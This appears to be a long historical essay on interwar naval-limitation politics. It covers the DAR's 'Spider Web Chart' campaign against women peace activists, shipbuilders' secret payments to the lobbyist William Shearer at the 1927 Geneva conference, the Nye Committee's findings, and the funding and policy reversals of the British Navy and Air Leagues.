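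The Daughters of the American Revolution (DAR) and the American Legion Auxiliary, the Legion's organization for women, worked together through the Women's Patriotic Conference on National Defense. Claire Oliphant, the Auxiliary's national president, convened the first conference in Washington in February 1925, and sixteen societies sent delegates. Erickson (2004), in *So much for men*, finds that it met every year into the 1950s and came to include between twenty-five and forty organizations representing over a million women. That total probably counts women more than once if they belonged to several of these societies. The DAR and the Auxiliary took turns running the conference until the DAR withdrew in 1933.

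Officers and congressmen told the delegates that the country lagged behind Britain and Japan in cruisers. After 1930, they also said that it could build 73,000 more tons of cruisers within the London treaty's limits. They praised the navy as a school of "self-restraint" and "clean-living" for young men. The conference sent newspapers and politicians resolutions that called for military preparedness and stricter immigration laws, and opposed diplomatic recognition of Soviet Russia and internationalism in general.

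### The spider web chart

Oliphant's conference was partly a response to the women who campaigned for disarmament. By then conservatives had a chart showing whom those women supposedly worked for. Lucia Maxwell, a DAR member, drew it while she was librarian of the Chemical Warfare Service, a branch of the War Department under Brigadier General Amos Fries. Erickson dates the chart to 1922, and the political scientist Jo Freeman dates it to May 1923. Freeman's date seems more likely, because the women who later complained about the chart said it described their organizations in 1922–23.

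The War Department already disagreed with the peace movement about the National Defense Act of 1920, which set the size of the peacetime army. Sklar and Baker (1998), in *How Did Women Peace Activists respond to "Red Scare" Attacks*, credit Secretary of War John W. Weeks with starting the campaign by touring the country to answer WILPF's criticism of the act. Fries followed his example. He had his own reason to dislike WILPF, which was campaigning against chemical warfare.

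Maxwell arranged the chart around a central column of women's organizations, including the League of Women Voters and the national parent-teacher association. Most belonged to the Women's Joint Congressional Committee, through which seventeen national societies coordinated their lobbying. Boxes in the margins named prominent women and described their supposed socialist or communist connections. Lines joined the boxes to the organizations, so a reader could trace one woman's alleged opinions through WILPF to the parent-teacher association. In her title, taken from the Lusk report, a New York legislative committee's study of radicalism, Maxwell described the "Socialist-Pacifist Movement" as an "integral part of International Socialism". At the foot she printed verses about "Miss Bolsheviki", who had come "to disarm America".

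Many of the connections in the *Spider Web Chart* (Maxwell, 1924) were wrong. WILPF did not belong to the Joint Congressional Committee, although some of the most damaging lines ran through it. Only seven of the committee's seventeen members took part in Frederick Libby's National Council for Prevention of War, and the parent-teacher association was not among the seven. The chart's editors judge that some of the affiliations in the boxes were true, most were distorted and some were false. According to Sklar and Baker, Maxwell even included the DAR.

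Henry Ford's newspaper, the *Dearborn Independent*, printed the chart on 22 March 1924, alongside the second of two articles on whether Bolshevists were using women's clubs. Copies also reached the American Defense Society, the federal Bureau of Investigation and the *Woman Patriot*, a paper founded by opponents of women's suffrage. An employers' association in Kentucky reprinted the articles as a leaflet. In May a New York unit of the Women's Overseas Service League (1924) unanimously passed a resolution accusing WILPF of seeking to abolish the army, the navy and "Property Privileges". A new version of the chart, *The Spider Web* (1927), was circulating by about January 1927. It sorted organizations by colour, with WILPF and Libby's council in yellow, the National Child Labor Committee in pink and the American Civil Liberties Union in red.

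The Joint Congressional Committee traced the chart to Fries's office, and in April 1924 Maud Wood Park, who had led the inquiry, took a letter of protest to Weeks. She reminded him that the committee's organizations contained twelve million women voters. Weeks replied two weeks later that he had ordered the Chemical Warfare Service to destroy its copies. He had also told Fries to notify everyone who had received the chart from his office that it contained errors and ask them to destroy it. But Ford's paper had published the chart more than three weeks before Weeks replied, and he apologized only for the errors, without withdrawing the general accusation. Carrie Chapman Catt, who had led the largest suffrage organization and was now working for peace, printed the correspondence in *Poison Propaganda* (Catt, 1924).

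Park's protest also had a drawback for the peace movement. One of her main points, that WILPF was not part of her committee, was true, but it protected the committee by separating it from the women Maxwell had attacked most directly. Catt regretted that the committee had left the others "out in the cold". Such an attack can succeed even when its targets refute it, if it leads cautious organizations to distance themselves from bolder ones.

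### Keeping peace speakers off platforms

The Legion and the DAR also tried to stop peace campaigners from speaking. After WILPF held its international congress in Washington in 1924, its American section chartered a railway coach, the "Pax Special", to take European delegates to a summer school in Chicago. Legion and DAR chapters accused the passengers of being foreign spies and pressed cities to cancel their meetings.

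Local members did not always go along with this. Helen Travis, a DAR member in Iron Mountain, Michigan, told Addams that the Chicago Legion had sent a special delivery letter and telegrams to stop a lecture there. The Iron Mountain Legion endorsed the lecture. Travis was sorry to hear that the DAR thought WILPF unpatriotic, and asked for copies of its papers. There is no count of the lectures this sort of pressure prevented. A small-town club less confident than Travis's might have chosen another speaker.

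Some of the opposition was covert. Sklar and Baker report that the War Department's Military Intelligence Division had WILPF members followed throughout the decade and worked with groups such as the Legion to keep records on supposed radicals. Intruders looking for information about members repeatedly broke into WILPF's New York office and stole or disturbed its files.

The DAR grew more aggressive after Grace Brosseau became president general in 1926. Members handed out pamphlets at their meetings. *Carrie Chapman Catt to Jane Addams* (Catt, 1927) describes several that Catt collected in California, which condemned other women's organizations. One, "The Common Enemy", claimed that more than 200 organizations, including WILPF, were serving a world revolutionary movement, and that liberals and "ultra" pacifists were largely its dupes. Much of this material came from men who specialized in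 it, such as Fred Marvin, a New York newspaper editor whom Catt had identified as a likely source in 1924. In 1927 the journalist Norman Hapgood edited *Professional Patriots*, a book exposing the people and organizations that produced such material.

*Adequate National Defense versus a National Peace Department* (Walker, 1927) shows how the DAR mixed argument with accusation. Walker made an argument about cost, citing a speaker who had put the navy at $2.53 per citizen in the fiscal year 1925 and the military establishment at $2.97. She also opposed a radical proposal, a constitutional amendment that would have made it illegal to prepare for war. But she treated its supporters as typical of the whole peace movement, and wrote of men "too proud, or too selfish, or too yellow to fight". Most of the organizations the DAR attacked wanted something much milder, such as arbitration or lower treaty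 limits.

### Addams and Catt reply

Jane Addams did not think the charges against her and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) were worth answering in public. In *Jane Addams to Carrie Chapman Catt* (1927), she suggested that it might be better to let her be "thrown to the lions", and thought that members of the Daughters of the American Revolution had taken up censorship because they "never had enough to do". She nevertheless answered Catt's questions about the charges. She said she was not a communist, a Bolshevist, a socialist or a dupe. She wrote that WILPF had never resolved that America should disarm first, though some of its Quaker members had once suggested it, and that it had voted down a pledge to refuse all service in wartime. She also explained that its resolution on "property privileges" concerned land reform and inheritance taxes in countries such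 as Hungary and Romania.

Addams also admitted that one resolution, passed at Zurich in 1919, might easily be read as a pledge against war service. Many of the charges, she wrote, rested on half-truths and statements taken out of context. These were harder to answer than invented charges because an accuser could cite a real page of a WILPF report, and the reply had to explain what the delegates had debated and which proposals they had rejected.

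Catt (1927) chose to fight back in *An Open Letter to the D.A.R.*, defending WILPF although she did not belong to it and disagreed with some of its policies. She wrote that the DAR's campaign had not unearthed a single Bolshevik. She also quoted a letter from President Coolidge, read at a dinner for Addams that January, which praised Addams's work for the poor and wished her strength for her work for peace, and asked, "Or is President Coolidge a dupe?"

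The DAR had its own letter from Coolidge, who in April had commended its members for believing in "adequate military defense". A newspaper editorial reprinted by Walker (1927), in *Editorial Comment on D.A.R.*, noted this with approval. Brosseau (1927), in *National Defense Work of D.A.R. Upheld*, cited his support and said Catt would not deter the society. She pointed out that "The Common Enemy" did not mention Addams by name, but this was a weak defence because it did name the organization Addams led. Brosseau also took Catt's anger as proof that the DAR was having an effect.

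### The revolt inside the DAR

Some of the DAR's own members objected too. In 1927 Helen Tufts Bailie of Cambridge, Massachusetts, discovered that the society's officers kept lists of "doubtful speakers". According to SNAC's *Bailie, Helen Tufts, 1874-1962*, the lists included Addams, the American Peace Society, and William Allen White, the Kansas editor who later sided with Hoover against Gardiner. Bailie made the lists public in February 1928 and followed with a pamphlet, *Our Threatened Heritage*, which fifteen other members signed as a Committee on Protest. JTA's *D. A. R. Policy is Assailed, Charged with Espionage by Protest Committee* (1928) describes her charge that the society ran a blacklist based on information from secret sources.

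At the DAR's convention that April, Eleanor St. Omer Roy, a Kansas delegate and local WILPF secretary, proposed that chapters choose their own speakers and vote on questions of national importance. Bailie similarly complained that Walker had committed the society to Wilbur's naval building bill without asking the members. The leadership won, and Bailie left the convention comparing Brosseau to King George and Walker to Lord North. In June the national board voted unanimously to expel her, as The New York Times' *D. A. R. Drops Mrs. Bailie* reported.

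The board said Bailie had admitted that when she wrote the pamphlet she had no proof that national officers were involved. Bailie (1928), in *Truth and Justice vs. the D.A.R. Court Martial*, replied that she had claimed personal knowledge only of the Massachusetts officers. By the time of her hearing she also had evidence that lists had gone to the Michigan and Kansas branches, and an affidavit that the names came from national headquarters. The affidavit only repeated what an official of another patriotic society had said. Still, it is hard to see how lists could have turned up in three states if only the Massachusetts officers were responsible.

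Bailie and others believed that men were directing the DAR's campaign. One observer claimed that military men wanted to confront WILPF but felt they could not attack a group of women, so they got other women to do it. Erickson doubts that the influence ran only one way. She argues that conservative women used the men's information and contacts for their own purposes and made their organizations' decisions themselves. Maxwell's chart fits her account quite well, because a DAR member made it using a general's library.

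### Did the attacks work?

Historians of conservative women argue that such attacks did lasting damage to women reformers. In *Battling Miss Bolsheviki*, Delegard argues that conservative women undercut respected reformers by linking them to foreign revolutions, and that most women's clubs stopped campaigning for social welfare as a result. In *Un-American Womanhood*, Nielsen describes a similar campaign against the Children's Bureau and the Sheppard-Towner Act, which funded health care for mothers and infants. The damage was serious, but it was mainly to welfare reform. Disarmament could have suffered less because it appealed to taxpayers and churches as well as women's clubs.

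The peace movement seems to have held together better. In January 1925, ten months after Ford printed the chart, nine national women's organizations met in Washington for Catt's first Conference on the Cause and Cure of War. By January 1931 eleven were cooperating in it. There was some trouble elsewhere. The Evening Star's *Peace Groups Strife Renewed in Two Centers at Capital* (1925) reported that a women's league had quit a national council. But *Frederick Libby and the American Peace Movement, 1921-1941* (Marabell, 1975) concludes that Libby, one of the patriots' favourite targets, brought peace activism a new respectability. A pro-navy writer for the U.S. Naval Institute also considered the movement strong, complaining in 1931 of its "active renewal" through "strongly intrenched societies" during the London negotiations. An opponent had some reason to exaggerate the threat, but is unlikely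 to have described a beaten movement this way.

An organization can survive and still lose invitations and allies, so WILPF's survival is weaker proof of its credibility than Sklar and Baker think. The attacks may also have made moderates more careful. The *Aims of the Conference* (1925), written for Catt's meeting, complained of opponents who yelped "Moscow Red". It then promised that the conference had "no quarrel with Army or Navy". However, Catt had supported the war effort in 1917 and removed socialist speakers from her suffrage organization, so she might have taken the same cautious position without pressure from the DAR.

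The tactic also exposed the DAR to ridicule. The Ohio State Journal's *Note on the Daughters of the American Revolution* (1927) joked about "those desperate two-gun men, Jane Addams and Florence Allen". In May 1928 people on the blacklist held a party in New York in Bailie's honour, and Time reported that some of them planned to incorporate as the "Sons and Daughters of the Blacklist". But this did the DAR's leaders little harm. They kept control of the society, and politicians went on addressing its meetings.

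The most certain harm to WILPF was lost time. Its policy was to write to its accusers and refute their claims one at a time, but the accusers could make new claims much faster than WILPF could refute them. To help Catt answer a few sentences from a hostile pamphlet, Addams sent her the reports of five international congresses, with the relevant pages marked.

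## Who paid for the big-navy campaigns?

Peace campaigners, accused of serving Moscow, accused arms makers in turn of paying for the opposition to naval limitation. They had much better evidence than the Daughters of the American Revolution (DAR) had for the Moscow charge. Steel executives helped run the US Navy League before the United States entered the First World War, and in 1927 three shipbuilders secretly employed a lobbyist at the Geneva naval conference. But most of the payments that came to light were small, and some of the businessmen involved supported limitation.

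### Tavenner's list

In 1915 the US Navy League was campaigning for a $500 million bond issue to pay for battleships and other armaments. That November Clyde Tavenner, a congressman from Illinois, announced that he would ask Congress to investigate the league and make J. P. Morgan and its other directors testify about their interests in arms firms. Robert Thompson, the league's president, threatened to sue. Tavenner understood Thompson to be claiming that nobody who had founded, directed or given money to the league had any stake in a company that would profit from the bonds.

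*Profits and the Navy League* (Tavenner, 1915) linked the league's officers to companies that sold armour plate to the navy. Morgan, a director of US Steel, had been the league's treasurer. His brother-in-law, Herbert Satterlee, had helped to incorporate the league and was its general counsel. Its vice-presidents included Henry Frick, another US Steel director, and George Sheldon, a director of Bethlehem Steel. Bethlehem and a subsidiary of US Steel had sold the navy $75 million of armour plate at an average of about $440 a ton. Government officials had made ten estimates of what the plate would cost to produce in a public factory, averaging $238 a ton. Tavenner calculated that the government could have saved at least $25 million, though his prices imply about $35 million.

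Thompson's denial was false if Tavenner reported it fairly. Thompson could have argued more narrowly that very rich men sat on so many boards that some were bound to have a link to the arms trade. Edward Stotesbury, a partner of Morgan's and an honorary vice-president of the league, was a director of sixty companies, banks and trusts, including the Cramp shipyard. His seat at Cramp is therefore weak evidence of why he supported the league.

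Tavenner had much less evidence about money. The donations he listed, all from 10 June 1915, add up to $4,100. The Morgan estate gave $2,000, US Steel's chairman Elbert Gary $1,000, the son of another US Steel director $1,000, and a director of Bethlehem $100. There may have been many more, which was one reason to want an inquiry. The more suggestive evidence is that the league had, in Tavenner's word, "cold-shouldered" the idea of a government armour plant. Such a plant would have given the navy more armour for the same money, so a society that cared only about the fleet had good reason to support it.

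Tavenner repeated the attack that December in a speech, *The Navy League Unmasked* (1915). In January 1916 he testified on a proposal to investigate the league's receipts and spending. The proposal, described in the Congressional Record (1916), also covered two other preparedness societies and an anti-war group, Labor's National Peace Council. Representative Gardner, a leading advocate of preparedness, admitted at the hearing that he had owned shares in a munitions company.

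### The shipbuilders' man at Geneva

Tavenner never showed that a company had paid someone to campaign for a larger navy. That evidence came from William Shearer, a lecturer and writer who called himself a nationalist and said he fought "internationalism, pacifism, and communism". In December 1926 Bethlehem and other shipbuilders hired him for $7,500 to promote the American merchant marine. The following spring Bethlehem Shipbuilding, Newport News Shipbuilding and American Brown Boveri, which owned the New York Shipbuilding Company, agreed to pay him $25,000 to attend the Geneva naval conference. Bethlehem's share of each fee was a third.

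According to the Nye Committee's *Report on Government Manufacture of Munitions* (1936), the navy had given the three companies $53,744,000 of work a few months before the Geneva conference opened, and an agreement on cruisers might have cancelled some of it. Clinton Bardo, the president of New York Shipbuilding, later said that his company had doubted whether it could stay in shipbuilding and had needed better information about the talks than the newspapers were printing. He insisted that Shearer had gone "as an observer only".

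Besides observing, Shearer gave reporters a daily handout of naval statistics and commentary. Wythe Williams of the *New York Times*, whose recollections appeared in *Time*, wrote that hardly any correspondent felt able to ignore it, and that even British reporters consulted Shearer's figures and had to admit they were correct. Hugh Gibson, who led the American delegation, also later said that Shearer's information was correct. But William Bridgeman, who led the British delegation, later accused Shearer of "violent attacks on Britain's policy and good faith" and "monstrous misstatements" about its proposals, in a letter to *The Times* of London quoted in the newspaper article *Naval Propaganda*. These accounts could all be true, since Shearer could have combined accurate tonnage figures with an unfair description of what the British wanted.

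It is less clear how much the US Navy helped Shearer. He testified that he used naval intelligence on British and Japanese plans for the conference, as the Taranaki Daily News' *Navy Propaganda Inquiry* (1929) reported, and that Admiral Pratt had urged him to go. Pratt would have been a strange ally, since he later supported the London treaty, and Shearer had an interest in making his mission sound official. Admiral Hilary Jones, the delegation's naval expert, said he had seen Shearer only once and never spoken to him. But the journalist Drew Pearson told senators that Shearer was with the naval experts "on many occasions", according to the Poverty Bay Herald's *U.S. Naval Scandal* (1929). Williams's account fits both statements, since he thought Shearer was on good terms with all the American delegates except Gibson and Jones.

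Shearer also lied about his employers. Three shipyards were paying him, but he wrote in a letter from Geneva to the secretary of the Church Peace Union, a religious peace organization, "I do not represent any company of any kind". A reporter or delegate who knew about the payments might have read his handouts more sceptically.

### The lawsuit and the hearings

Bethlehem ended the arrangement after rumours about it spread in December 1927. Eugene Grace, the president of Bethlehem Steel, claimed that he and Charles Schwab, the chairman, had not heard of Shearer until then. Grace said he ordered the dismissal because employing a known propagandist was against company policy. Shearer claimed instead that Frank Kellogg, the Secretary of State, had threatened to revive a $15 million government lawsuit against Bethlehem unless it got rid of him. This is weak evidence, because Shearer said he had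 heard it from Bardo, who did not work for Bethlehem.

The affair might have stayed a rumour if Shearer had not sued the three companies in 1929 for another $257,655 in pay. Time's *National Affairs* reported his claim that he had spent a six-figure sum to "break up the Geneva Disarmament Conference". Hoover was then negotiating with Britain over cruisers, and on 6 September he denounced the arrangement and told the Attorney General to consider what the government could do. Hoover (1929), in *Statement on Disclosures of Propagandizing Against Naval Reduction*, accepted that any American could campaign openly for a larger navy but objected to companies with naval contracts doing so in secret. By this standard, he had much less reason to complain about the US Navy League, which published its arguments under its own name.

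Senator William Borah of Idaho, who had sponsored the resolution that led to the Washington conference, now obtained a Senate inquiry into Shearer. The Senate Naval Affairs Committee's hearings, published as *Alleged activities at Geneva Conference* (1930), ran from 20 September 1929 to 11 January 1930. According to the Australian Press Association, Bardo testified that the three companies had paid Shearer about $46,750 in all. In his own complaint, Shearer put the total at more than $50,000. Schwab said he had learned of the deal many months afterwards. Asked who was responsible, he hesitantly named S. W. Wakeman, the vice-president who ran Bethlehem's eastern shipyards.

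Schwab and Grace may have been telling the truth about this, since Bethlehem's share of the Geneva fee was only about $8,300, which a vice-president could probably approve without consulting the head office. The claim that Shearer was merely an observer is much harder to believe, and Borah asked whether the executives were "living in an intellectual cave." Grace admitted that Shearer had been "for years an active propagandist" on naval policy, and Wakeman could have found this out as easily as Grace did.

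Some big-navy sympathizers wanted the inquiry to cover peace campaigners too. Richard Washburn Child, a former ambassador to Italy, urged Borah to investigate church lobbyists and "fanatic pacifists" who did not disclose their funding. The *Chicago Tribune* ran a cartoon of a peace propagandist hiding under a table beside a big-navy one, with the caption "Drag 'em all out". Child offered no evidence of a secret peace lobbyist comparable to Shearer, but he was right that the case for disclosure applied to both sides.

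### Did Shearer wreck the conference?

Shearer claimed that he had changed events. He boasted that "as a result of my activities" eight 10,000-ton cruisers were under construction, and that the failure at Geneva had put a $740 million building programme before Congress. In March 1929 he wrote to Homer Ferguson, the president of Newport News, that a secret British document he had obtained had influenced the Senate's handling of a bill for fifteen cruisers. The United Press Association's *American Shipbuilders* reported that the letter came out at the hearings.

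These claims deserve little weight. Shearer was asking for a quarter of a million dollars and needed to show he had earned it. The navy had given the shipbuilders their contracts before the conference opened, so he could at most have helped to protect the work. His own testimony also counts against the idea that he had turned the American delegation. According to the Australian Press Association's *Big Navy Propaganda*, he said that none of the delegates had wanted the talks to fail.

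People who watched Shearer work rated his influence more highly. Pearson called him a real influence against Anglo-American goodwill. Williams thought that if Shearer's job had been to ruin the talks, people in Geneva would have said he "earned his money". But reporters mostly saw the part of the conference in which Shearer was active, and were less able to judge the private negotiations.

The dispute over cruisers better explains the breakdown, since the American and British positions were far apart before Shearer arrived. He probably made the press coverage more hostile and a compromise a little harder to defend at home. There is no good evidence that the delegations would have agreed without him.

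### What the Nye Committee added

The Senate returned to the subject in 1934, when it set up a committee under Gerald Nye of North Dakota to investigate the munitions industry. One of its members, Homer Bone of Washington, kept a copy of Tavenner's 1915 speech among his papers. The committee spent 38 days on naval shipbuilding, heard 67 witnesses and obtained profit figures that the navy had never seen:

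| Ship | Builder | Profit | Profit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chester* | New York Shipbuilding | $2,946,706 | 36.9% |
| *Augusta* | Newport News | $2,800,945 | 35% |
| *Houston* | Newport News | $2,800,945 | 35% |
| *Indianapolis* | New York Shipbuilding | $3,007,049 | 33.4% |
| *Northampton* | Bethlehem | $2,200,000 | 25.4% |
| *Ranger* (aircraft carrier) | Newport News | $3,050,000 | 23.1% |
| *Portland* | Bethlehem | $2,058,796 | 21.8% |

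The companies supplied these figures themselves, and the committee lacked the staff to check them, but they show that cruisers were very profitable. *Chester*, *Augusta*, *Houston* and *Northampton*, which the navy ordered in 1927, earned their builders about $10.7 million. The total Bardo said the companies had paid Shearer was less than half of one per cent of that. If he had even a slight chance of protecting the orders, he was worth the fee, so the companies did not need to believe that he could make a conference fail by himself.

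The committee suspected that the builders also divided the navy's contracts among themselves, though it could not prove collusion. It wrote in its report, "If there were no conversations about bidding among them, there was telepathy." Navy officials had told Congress that the profit on *Chester* was $983,000, a third of what the company reported to the committee.

The committee noted that Shearer had promoted a war scare with England in 1928 and 1929 while shipbuilders were paying him, so at least one company apparently kept using him after Bethlehem dropped him. The shipbuilders had also paid for a pamphlet in which he attacked private citizens, including Franklin D. Roosevelt and Newton D. Baker, a former Secretary of War. The newspaper publisher William Randolph Hearst gave him a further $5,000 in 1929. The Nye Committee found discrepancies between what the shipbuilders told it and what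 they had told the Senate in 1929.

Shearer was only a small part of the industry's lobbying. Shipbuilders spent over $140,000 on getting the Merchant Marine Act of 1928 through Congress, about three times what Bardo said they had paid Shearer. In 1932 the president of Bath Iron Works in Maine used a friendly newspaper syndicate to spread an alarming story about Japanese intentions, and members of Congress from Maine acted on a pending appropriation bill as a result. The Washington representative of another yard, United Drydocks, claimed in 1934 that he could get a bill through Congress for $50,000. He may have been boasting, but the committee also found that shipbuilders had helped place congressmen on particular committees.

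Two of the committee's other findings complicate the idea that industry was directing the big-navy movement. The committee saw signs that the navy was using the shipbuilders to lobby for its own interests, so influence also ran from the navy to the industry. And a vice-president of Newport News had thought it better "to kill the Navy bill entirely" than to let government yards build some of the ships. He wanted the contracts more than the ships themselves, which were what the members of the US Navy League wanted. The committee's summary of the shipbuilders' influence and lobbying does not mention the league. That does not rule out donations, but the summary would probably have mentioned the league if it had been the industry's main instrument.

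### The British leagues and the arms firms

Britain held its own inquiry in 1935 and 1936, after years of books and speeches about "merchants of death". The Royal Commission on the Private Manufacture of and Trading in Arms sat in public 22 times. Philip Noel-Baker, a Labour politician and disarmament campaigner, gave evidence and then published a book, *The Private Manufacture of Armaments*. He argued that arms firms used patriotic societies to create demand for their products.

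His strongest example was the Air League, which did for aircraft what the British Navy League did for ships. In 1926 the aircraft manufacturer Frederick Handley Page offered it £5,000 a year for two years if it appointed P. R. C. Groves, an air-power theorist, as its secretary general and gave him a free hand. Handley Page said he wanted no control over policy. The league accepted, but someone leaked the story to *The Times* and Handley Page withdrew the offer. During the World Disarmament Conference another manufacturer, John Siddeley, suggested that the Air League act to protect British air interests. The league then appointed J. A. Chamier, a former technical director in the Vickers-Supermarine aircraft group, as its new secretary general, and Siddeley contributed to his salary. Noel-Baker told the commission that the Air League should publish its list of donors and have no connection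 with the industry.

The British Navy League was more careful about its funding. *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain* recounts that in 1930 the league turned down a scheme for shipbuilding, steel and arms firms to support its lectures and educational work. Charles Craven, the managing director of Vickers, told the royal commission that the league had refused subscriptions from his company. Lord Lloyd, the league's president, thought it "imperative" that nobody could justly accuse it of living on arms money.

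Yet late in 1934 Lloyd discovered that the league had been receiving money from Vickers, as well as donations from Craven himself. He told the executive committee that he had never been "so badly let down". At the same meeting the committee decided to return a £100 cheque to Imperial Chemical Industries because the company made armaments. Lloyd's anger suggests that the rule was sincere, but the league made a large exception for the Sea Cadet Corps, its organization for training boys. It accepted Vickers's contributions to the corps, and in 1938 Lloyd wrote to Craven to ask for more. The league also printed arms manufacturers' advertisements in its magazine.

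The league and the arms firms also had some people in common. Lord Sydenham, deputy president of the league from 1926 to 1932, served on the board of Armstrong Whitworth. Leo Amery, another prominent member, became a director of the shipbuilder Cammell Laird in 1933. Noel-Baker thought the companies benefited whether or not they paid, because the league's campaigns gave them "free publicity of a particularly powerful kind". That is a fair point, but it would apply to anyone who argued for more ships, including people the firms did not pay.

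The commission shared Noel-Baker's concern that arms firms were using societies such as the Air League to exert indirect influence, but it proposed no concrete action against the manufacturers. *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain* concludes that neither league was simply a mouthpiece for the manufacturers. This is convincing for the British Navy League but harder to accept for the Air League, which twice agreed to let a manufacturer help pay for its choice of chief official.

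### Lady Houston's money

The largest known gifts to the British Navy League came from Lady Houston, who did not make arms. She was the very rich widow of a shipowner, owned the right-wing *Saturday Review* and loathed Ramsay MacDonald. In the early 1930s she gave £5,000 to the Sea Cadet Corps, and in 1936 she gave the league £10,000 for a national propaganda campaign. The second gift equalled Handley Page's whole offer to the Air League and was a hundred times the size of the cheque that the Navy League had returned to Imperial Chemical Industries.

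She gave money for political reasons. She complained of the millions that MacDonald had "treacherously wasted" on peace conferences, and she offered £100,000 to support a right-wing Conservative scheme to make Lloyd the country's leader. *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain* also names Lord Nuffield, the car manufacturer, as a backer of both the Sea Cadet Corps and Oswald Mosley's New Party. A society that refused arms money could therefore still depend on a few rich people with strong opinions, and the royal commission had little reason to ask about them, given its subject.

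The £10,000 came too late to do much against naval limitation, because the powers were already giving up limits on fleet size. By October 1936 the league's executive committee felt that the need for "extensive and intensive lecturing" had passed for the time being, and it turned to merchant shipping and the cadets.

Both leagues had been short of money while limitation was being debated. The British Navy League reported in 1931 that the Depression had forced some members to reduce or withhold their subscriptions. The Air League's chairman warned the next year that it would go bankrupt without immediate help, and this shortage probably contributed to its later dependence on Siddeley. Arms firms could have bought the leagues cheaply if they had been determined to do so.

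### Businessmen who wanted limits

Many of the people whom critics suspected of paying for the big-navy movement approved of the Washington treaty in 1922, including Schwab and Gary, who was one of the donors on Tavenner's list. The treaty scrapped or cancelled ships that would have used a great deal of armour plate. But steel companies sold most of their output to civilian customers, and their executives, like other businessmen, hoped that a smaller navy would mean lower taxes. The Nye Committee similarly found in the *Report of the Special Committee on Investigation of the Munitions Industry* (1936) that almost none of the American munitions companies made only military goods, and that many of the navy's largest suppliers, such as General Electric and Westinghouse, sold mainly to civilians.

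For shipyards, however, orders for a few cruisers could decide whether a yard stayed open, because battleship construction was suspended and there was little demand for merchant ships. This may be why Bethlehem's chairman favoured limitation while a manager in its shipyard business hired Shearer. Only a small part of American industry had a financial interest in defeating the treaties, and the rest of business had reasons to support them.

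The evidence supports several of the peace movement's specific charges. Shipbuilders paid a secret agent, arms firms gave money to patriotic societies, and the same men sometimes sat on the boards of both. But the evidence does not show that this money created the opposition to limitation. Naval officers such as Knox opposed the Washington treaty because they thought it weakened the fleet, and the DAR had its own reasons for fighting pacifists. When shipbuilders wanted to influence a conference, they hired Shearer directly, and the $32,500 they agreed to pay him for his two assignments was more than the $30,000 a year the US Navy League was raising in 1931.

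## Why did the British Navy League first support naval limitation and then oppose it?

The British Navy League's executive committee published a request for a naval limitation treaty in January 1921, before anyone had called a conference, whereas the US Navy League accepted the Washington treaty after governments had signed it. In 1922 the British league lost its president, chairman and general secretary over the new policy and very nearly ceased to exist. By 1930 it had different leaders, who were campaigning against any further limits on the fleet.

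### The case for an agreement

V. Biscoe Tritton, the league's chairman, and Rear-Admiral Ronald Hopwood, its general secretary, led the change. Their committee set out its reasons in twelve points, which a New Zealand newspaper printed in full as *Future Naval Policy*. With the German fleet gone, the committee saw no other naval power that threatened civilisation.

The committee also argued that if one country claimed command of the seas, the others had to compete or submit. New inventions were making warships obsolete faster, so a lead in one type of ship would only move the competition to another. Even cautious terms like "defence" and "adequate navy" encouraged competition, because people could judge whether a navy was adequate only by comparing it with foreign ones. The committee concluded that an international agreement was the only alternative to competitive building.

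This was close to what the peace societies believed, and it undermined the league's prewar appeal for enough ships to keep Britain safe. The committee was now arguing that each country's search for safety drove its rivals to build warships, a problem political scientists later called the security dilemma.

The proposal was more conventional. Britain and the United States would jointly invite the main naval powers to a conference on sharing the "guardianship" of the seas. Most of the delegates would be senior naval officers. The committee thought that seamen cooperated more readily than people in any other occupation, and it remembered how British and American crews had worked together against German submarines in 1917. At the Geneva conference of 1927, however, the navies' influence helped to prevent an agreement.

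Financial concerns also contributed to the league's support for limitation. Admiral Lowther Grant, a former naval attaché in Washington, told members in March 1922 that unemployment might soon bring on something close to a revolution, "and then good-bye to the navy altogether". He also pointed out that the Admiralty itself had agreed to the reduction in capital ships. In *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain*, the historian Rowan Thompson judges that the policy suited the political and financial climate of the time, but many of the league's members were less happy with it.

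### The revolt of 1921–22

Five senior members of the executive committee resigned, and many local branches objected. In October 1921, a month before the Washington conference, the committee filled two columns of *The Times* with a second statement, which urged the country to think of "Sea Service" instead of "Sea Power". *Scaremongering or Preparedness* (Mackenzie, 2015) quotes a critic who called the statement "one of the most grotesque documents ever published".

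Patrick Hannon, a Conservative MP who had been the league's general secretary from 1911 to 1918, resigned that autumn. He complained that the league had become "a bedraggled and demoralised kitchen-maid of the League of Nations Union". Arnold White, a naval journalist who had devoted twenty-seven years to it, thought it was now "apparently a Branch of the League of Nations".

On 12 January 1922 Hannon took the dispute to the league's governing body, the Grand Council, where the branches had delegates. *Navy League Policy*, a report in the *Otago Daily Times*, records that the council passed his resolution by 31 votes to 21. The council regretted that the committee had changed the policy without consulting it, and insisted on approving any future change. It committed the league to the one-power standard, meaning a fleet as strong as any other single country's. It also ordered the league to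 end all association, "direct or indirect", with the League of Nations Union.

This resolution did not oblige the league to oppose the Washington treaty, which the powers signed a few weeks later. The treaty met the one-power standard in capital ships by giving Britain the same tonnage as the United States. Hannon's supporters seem to have objected less to the treaty's terms than to the committee's idealism, its failure to consult them and its dealings with the union.

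The committee took the resolution as a vote of no confidence and resigned. The argument resumed at the annual meeting on 10 March. *The Navy League*, a later report in the *Otago Daily Times*, describes a long session in which members interrupted speakers with cries of "Shame!" and "No personalities!" Tritton welcomed the results of the Washington conference and denied that the league had abandoned its founding principle, which he described as adequate naval protection for British subjects and trade. A year earlier, his committee had argued that talk of adequate navies led to arms races.

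Tritton also accused Hannon of having supported, and in many cases helped to draft, the resolutions he was now attacking. The dates partly support this. The two men had fallen out over a motion about the British delegation to Washington, and Harding did not propose the conference until July 1921, so Hannon must have stayed on the committee for about six months after it published the twelve points. Hannon said he had resigned because the committee had completely reversed its policy. He may have tolerated the first statement but not the second.

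White's main target was Hopwood, who had joined a League of Nations sub-committee in a private capacity after checking that his colleagues did not mind. White said he admired the admiral but thought his "high ideals as to the future of mankind" unsuited to the job, and asked him to resign. Another critic, Professor Bostock Hill, had discovered that the Navy League had changed its motto from "Keep Watch" to "Service and Sacrifice", and wondered whether this meant sacrificing the country's interests.

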